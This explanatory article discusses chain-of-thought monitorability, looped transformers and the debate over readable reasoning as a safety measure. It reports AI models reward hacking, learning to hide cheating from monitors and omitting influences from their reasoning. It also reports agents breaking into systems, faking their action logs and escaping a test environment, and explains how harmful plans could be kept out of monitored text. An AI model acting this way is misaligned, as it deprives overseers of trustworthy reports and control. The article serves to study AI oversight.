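The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested unwritten reasoning only on mathematics in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested earlier reached at most about 6 minutes. AISI's figure also depends on estimated human times, but it suggests a jump of about the same size as the September study did.

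### Questions with several steps

Rohan Subramani at first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems during training. He wrote 24 prompts, mostly questions that required several facts in a row, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens for any answer.

One group of questions asked for a chemical element. The model had to identify a city, recall which inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and find the element with that atomic number. Subramani changed only how the question identified the city:

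| How the question identified the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70 and 62 percent could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Both models always failed to decode a short cipher from one example.

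He also estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes. So Astra fails some two-minute questions even though its horizon in mathematics is far longer. This can happen because human working time doesn't distinguish between work a transformer can do in parallel and work it must do in sequence. A transformer can check many cases side by side, which would take a person a long time. Working through five facts that each depend on the last takes a person little time but uses up a transformer's layers.

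In the September study, researchers also added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. The numbers contained no information about the answer, but Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points. The extra tokens gave the network more positions where it could compute in parallel, so text can make a model more capable even if it contains no reasoning.

### Running the same layers twice

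Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that it uses *recurrent depth*, as Kahn (2026) discusses in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. A model of this kind, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. If f stands for a block of layers and h for the activations, an ordinary transformer computes f(h), while one with two loops computes

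f(f(h))

Unlike a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, a looped transformer restarts its loops for every token. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through attention, as in an ordinary transformer. The looped transformer's opaque depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, no matter how much text it writes.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka considers looping a small change. His example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Running them twice takes nearly twice as much computation as running them once, but no more memory. A model with 44 separate layers would do just as much computation per token without writing it down.

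*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes a response to the report from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to The Information, OpenAI limits Astra's looping to keep its chain of thought readable. The post's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops of a fairly shallow network.

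A factor of two in depth could be enough to explain a jump from 3 minutes to 15 or more. The same post cites a finding from the *Think Fast* project that 1.3 times as many layers were enough to double a model's horizon. At that rate, twice as many layers would multiply the horizon by about six, taking GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19. This calculation shows only that modest extra depth could lengthen the horizon a lot, because the finding comes from open models that also differed in other ways, loops probably help less than new layers, and Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5.

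Subramani suggests how looping might help with chains of facts. Transformers seem to retrieve many facts in their earlier layers. A model that finds the name of a city only in its later layers can't go back to look up that city's airport, but a looped model can try again on its next pass. It also carries forward its full activations, which hold far more information than one written word.

More loops do not always make a model better. Nanbeige's developers found that passes beyond the second barely improved the model and made training much slower. The post about Astra includes an AI-written literature summary, which lists one research model, Huginn, that trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64, but has only 3.5 billion weights. The largest looped model in the summary has 20 billion weights and uses two loops.

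### Less scratch work, or hidden steps?

Astra's written reasoning could also have become shorter simply because Astra is a better model. Raschka (2026) argues in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. The introduction to a Chinese version, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, gives his comparison of two GPT-5.6 models. Luna needs 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

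Broader evidence suggests that general ability and unwritten reasoning rise together. A model's *perplexity* measures how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning can do more without a chain of thought afterwards. A plausible reason is that human writers skip steps, so a model can better predict the result of a calculation in their text if it can do the missing steps in one pass.

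Raschka's explanation accounts well for shorter chains of thought, but less well for Subramani's results. In those tests, neither Astra nor Sol wrote out any reasoning that could be shortened, and even a model that never backtracks still has to get from Einstein's birthplace to the element. Subramani objects that greater intelligence is not a mechanism, and that something in the network must allow more reasoning steps in a row. The mechanism could be looping, but it could also be a larger network that uses its layers better, as Raschka's remark about model size implies.

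Astra's looped architecture and its ability to predict text may both help it reason without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, and some architecture changes each improved this kind of reasoning. Separating the two effects in Astra would require comparing it with an unlooped model that predicts text equally well.

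### What readable text costs

The depth argument shows that long reasoning must go through tokens, but the tokens don't have to make sense to people. They usually do because models first learn from human writing. Later training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so developers who want readable text may have to give something up for it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early version of the model that was trained by reinforcement learning alone and mixed languages in its chains of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the model's reasoning easier to read, but DeepSeek measured a slight drop in performance. Legibility directly reduced power in this case, but the reward covered only the choice of language, and a chain of thought entirely in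 English can still be impossible to follow.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other AI models could follow, then gave a clear answer. These passages were more common on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer from the legible parts alone, its accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggests that the illegible passages helped it reach correct answers.

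But when Jose had a model answer the same questions repeatedly, its more legible attempts were right about as often as the others. If models reasoned better in illegible text, the legible attempts should have been right less often. Deleting parts of half-finished reasoning could hurt a model for other reasons, since the remaining parts may no longer fit together. Astra's gain from a list of numbers also shows that a model can benefit from text with useless content. Jose's results are therefore good evidence that models sometimes use text people can't read, but much weaker evidence that they need it.

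*Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes another trade-off. A developer can often reach the same level of ability with either a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model's longer text usually reveals more about what it is doing, but running it takes more computation in total. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation the "monitorability tax". The developer spends more money and time but keeps the ability, much as weight-sparse models can match ordinary ones if they get enough extra compute.

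Systems may also lose power because developers hold back some designs. If Astra would be stronger with more loops, OpenAI is giving up some power by limiting them to keep the reasoning in the text. The results from Nanbeige suggest that the loss could be small, but that model is far smaller than Astra, and the best number of loops may differ at Astra's size.

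## The dispute over readable reasoning as a safety property

Whether OpenAI's limit on Astra's looping is a good tradeoff depends on how much safety readable reasoning provides. In July 2025, 41 researchers from rival companies and several institutes jointly argued for protecting readable reasoning. When Astra appeared fourteen months later, some of them publicly disagreed about how much danger readable reasoning was in.

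### The 2025 position paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers use an automated monitor to read a model's reasoning and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. Korbak and Balesni's colleagues on the paper included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

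Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to reveal bad intentions. The first, necessity, is that a transformer can do long step-by-step work only by writing it down, usually in a form people can understand. The second, propensity, is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity is the firmer basis, but it covers only hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require hard reasoning, though they consider this likely for plans that involve avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer.

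Models have written plans to cheat in their reasoning, including the words "Let's hack". Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, but when they train it to reason, they usually reward only the final result. Nothing in that training directly penalises the model for writing such plans.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks. GPT-4o could tell when o3-mini was exploiting flaws in the tasks' scoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later compared kinds of monitoring in 24 test environments and found that, in almost all of them, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers.

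### Why the opportunity is fragile

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because ordinary decisions about training could destroy it. If developers greatly increase training that rewards only correct answers, the model's written reasoning may drift away from plain English. If they reward the reasoning itself for looking good, it may stop reflecting how the model decides. Baker and colleagues had already seen this second problem when they penalised a model for writing about cheating and it learned to cheat without writing about it.

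Training a model's answers to please people can also change its reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. New architectures that allow long unwritten reasoning are a further risk.

The paper recommends that developers build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. For instance, if monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends making monitorability a key metric in such decisions.

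Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if this made the model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They also decline to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because companies might then train it to avoid embarrassment. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly for this reason.

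According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. TNW points out that inputs and outputs are what remains when a model's reasoning is no longer in text.

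### The argument over Astra

The Information reported on Astra's looped design on 1 September 2026. Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post about the dispute, quotes his reasons. He inferred from the report that Astra still depended on written reasoning, though less than before. He mainly feared that developers would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in activations, which researchers call "neuralese". Two days later he wrote that Astra seemed to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

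Pachocki replied within hours of the original report that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If rivals wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might give up on it too. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said that the reasons did not depend on architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, published a few days later, he gave three:

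- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better initial training on text lets models do more without writing anything down.

OpenAI's evaluations found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that greater ability explains the whole decline, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. The post also argues that people should hope OpenAI is wrong about the cause. Developers can correct a mistake in design or training, but they have far fewer ways to stop a decline that occurs simply because models improve.

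Later research supports parts of both explanations. OpenAI's November study that linked unwritten reasoning to both text prediction and architecture also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. A year earlier, it had found no meaningful loss of monitorability in two large reinforcement learning runs. AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

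### Was readable reasoning ever a lasting safeguard?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who was not among the 41 researchers, thought that efforts to protect readable reasoning had been worthwhile, but that the reasoning was always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety. He expected any strategy that depends on it to fail eventually, so he thought developers should not make it a principle and should look for much broader ways to make models legible.

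Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that if a safeguard is useful now and has no replacement, its eventual failure is no reason to break it early. Achiam answered that his objection went beyond eventual failure. He considered the technique an unsound basis for safety and thought coordinating everyone around it was a bad strategy. Shavit pointed to the research, much of it from OpenAI, that measures how far developers can rely on the technique.

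Shavit's reply is convincing about the next few years, and Achiam may still be right about the long term. What they do next depends largely on how soon something better than readable reasoning arrives. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" predicted that within a year, monitoring a network's internals would work at least as well as reading its reasoning. Greenblatt thought this could happen only if the reasoning lost its value. Interpretability research supports his caution, since researchers can so far explain only parts of ordinary models, and the most readable models are small. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 paper, also rejected the idea that interpretability makes readable reasoning unnecessary. He called readable reasoning the best current tool for both safety and interpretability.

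### Seeing errors and bad aims

The most direct argument for readable reasoning is that people can find a fault before it does harm. Gao and colleagues, for example, read a sparse model's circuit and predicted that the model would miscount brackets. A monitor that reads a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought can likewise stop the model before it cheats. But a chain of thought, unlike a circuit, is not the computation itself, so it is *faithful* only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

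In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably changed its choice, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

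A reader of one of these unfaithful explanations would see a sensible argument for the chosen answer and no sign of what had prompted it. This resembles Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, except that here the misleading text came before the answer.

These results weaken the case for monitoring less than they seem to, because a model can use a simple hint with almost no reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used some hints that were too complicated to follow without written working. The models nearly always wrote the working down. This fits the distinction between reasoning a model needs to write down and reasoning it only tends to write down. A monitor can therefore miss a simple influence on a model and still catch a complicated plan, but it will catch less as models learn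 to do longer tasks without writing.

*Astra is hard to monitor* adds that even when a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning may not reveal a bad aim. In its example, someone planning a revolution knows that the secret police read their notebook, but can still use it for train times and the price of eggs, as long as they never mention the revolution. Similarly, a harmful task might require written reasoning only about the parts that look innocent.

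Even a completely faithful account does not make a system's aims good. Anyone could read MYCIN's rules, but following its advice would still have let the cholera patient die. Someone has to notice the fault and know how to correct it, and correcting a language model is difficult. A developer who trains away the sentences that express a bad aim may remove the evidence but leave the aim in place. OpenAI accepts this limit in the document it published with Astra, where it calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm and monitoring an additional layer of protection.

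### Assigning responsibility

Readable reasoning might also help people decide who is to blame when an AI system causes harm. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable by making them harder to scrutinize. They begin with incidents from that year. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies.

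After incidents like these, it matters whether the agent obeyed a harmful instruction, misunderstood a reasonable one, or pursued something nobody had asked for. The first would suggest that the user was responsible and the last that the developer was, yet the agent's actions might be identical in all three cases. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' reasoning. They could not simply trust the records of the agents' actions, because the agents had faked some of those records.

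But using a model's written reasoning as evidence gives companies a motive to make it less reliable. If a court could treat the text as a confession, the easiest way for a developer to protect itself would be to train the model to write nothing incriminating. Korbak and colleagues name legal risk as one of the pressures that could make publishing the reasoning backfire. Holding developers accountable would then require rules against such training as well as access to the text.

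Courts can also assign responsibility without knowing anyone's reasons. In many places, the owner of a dog that bites someone has to pay, and no one needs to find out why it bit. Lawmakers could likewise make AI developers liable for harm their models cause. Developers would then have to compensate victims even if the model were opaque, but might not learn what to repair.

### Checking a stated model of the world

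Some researchers want to make a system's assumptions about the world readable, and rely less on its account of its own thinking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and takes no actions. One part forms theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the data, the system takes all of them into account instead of relying on one.

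A Scientist AI could guard an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. People could examine the theories behind the estimates, much as scientists examine one another's theories.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), with Bengio among them, aim for something closer to proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, M; a precise statement of what counts as safe, S; and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. In a version that uses probabilities, the verifier has to establish that

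if the world behaves as M describes, the probability that the system violates S is at most ε

where ε is some very small number. The AI system itself can be an opaque neural network, as long as people can check M, S and the proof. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, since the system does not certify itself. A separate verifier certifies it, as Alexander's higher-ranked machines certify lower ones.

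A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the model M. Suppose that M, like MYCIN, had variables for bacteria and antibiotics but none for death. A verifier could then prove that a program always prescribes a drug that kills the bacteria, and the proof would be valid even if the program let cholera patients die.

This matters less for narrow systems. Engineers can write a model of a pump or a computer chip that covers nearly everything relevant. An AI system that gives general advice or runs a company could affect almost anything, so its model would have to cover people, politics and other AI systems. Cyc showed how hard it is to write such knowledge by hand. A learned model could be much broader but might be as hard to read as the system it was supposed to check. Bengio's proposal has a similar difficulty because it would use large neural networks to form theories and calculate probabilities.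 People might be able to read a theory but have no way to check that the network had calculated its consequences correctly.

### Whether a costly rule can survive competition

All these proposals assume that developers will keep their systems legible even when opaque ones work better. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worry less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies may copy the design and take it further. It also reports that in some studies, looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Nanbeige's looped model, by contrast, saved memory but little computation. Companies also have a commercial reason to dislike readable reasoning, since rivals can train cheaper models on it.

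A company that accepts a large disadvantage to keep its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to one that does not, and the leading models would then be opaque anyway. Pachocki's worry about a race therefore makes sense even if Astra's own design is harmless. Tomek Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI by the time of the dispute, said he would love the leading companies to commit to never training an unmonitorable model at the frontier. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the 41 researchers, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Pachocki wants mandatory safety requirements, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

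OpenAI has made its own commitment in the document it published with Astra. The company promises not to accept further losses of monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It doesn't give a number or a test for that limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached it.

Micah Carroll of OpenAI gives a reason why competition might help. He expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because a small remaining flaw in a model's aims can do more damage as models become more capable. Customers may also refuse to give important work to a system that nobody can supervise. But this incentive protects the company and its customers much better than everyone else. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face harmed a company that had not chosen to run OpenAI's agents.

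How long a rule lasts therefore depends partly on how much it reduces performance or raises running costs. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, the model's performance fell only slightly, and a company could easily accept that loss. Few companies would voluntarily keep a rule that made their models several times as expensive to run as a rival's.

### Does the system have to know itself?

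These arguments all depend on whether someone else can read the relevant part of an AI system's procedure. None of them requires the system to know anything about itself. A monitor can find a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning even if the model cannot describe how it reasons, and a verifier can check a system that has no access to its own code.

In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI compared two kinds of evidence, a model's reasoning and its self-reports. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint or done "something sketchy". Monitors' accuracy improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up than when they saw only its reply. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their replies but revealed more in their reasoning. These preliminary results come from four models and a few kinds of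 question, but they suggest that text a model writes for its own use can be better evidence than what it tells people about itself.

Some self-knowledge may make a system's reasoning harder to read. Pachocki's second reason for the decline in monitoring is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warn that models that understand their situation may learn to avoid detection. A model that knows which of its thoughts a monitor can read is better able to keep the others out of the text. MYCIN could not have done this because it had no information about who read its explanations or why.

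Self-knowledge can still help if the system reports it honestly. The introspection adapters gave auditors useful leads about hidden behaviour, and Pachocki hopes to combine readable reasoning with methods that use a network's internals. But auditors have to check leads from self-reports against the model's behaviour or activations before relying on them. A self-report no one can check offers little protection against a system with bad aims, because such a system has a reason to lie.

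People will do less and less of this checking themselves. AISI describes it as typical for one leading AI model to monitor another's actions and reasoning, and OpenAI found that larger and more capable models generally make better monitors. The best monitor may therefore be as opaque as the model it watches, and people still have to decide whether to trust it.
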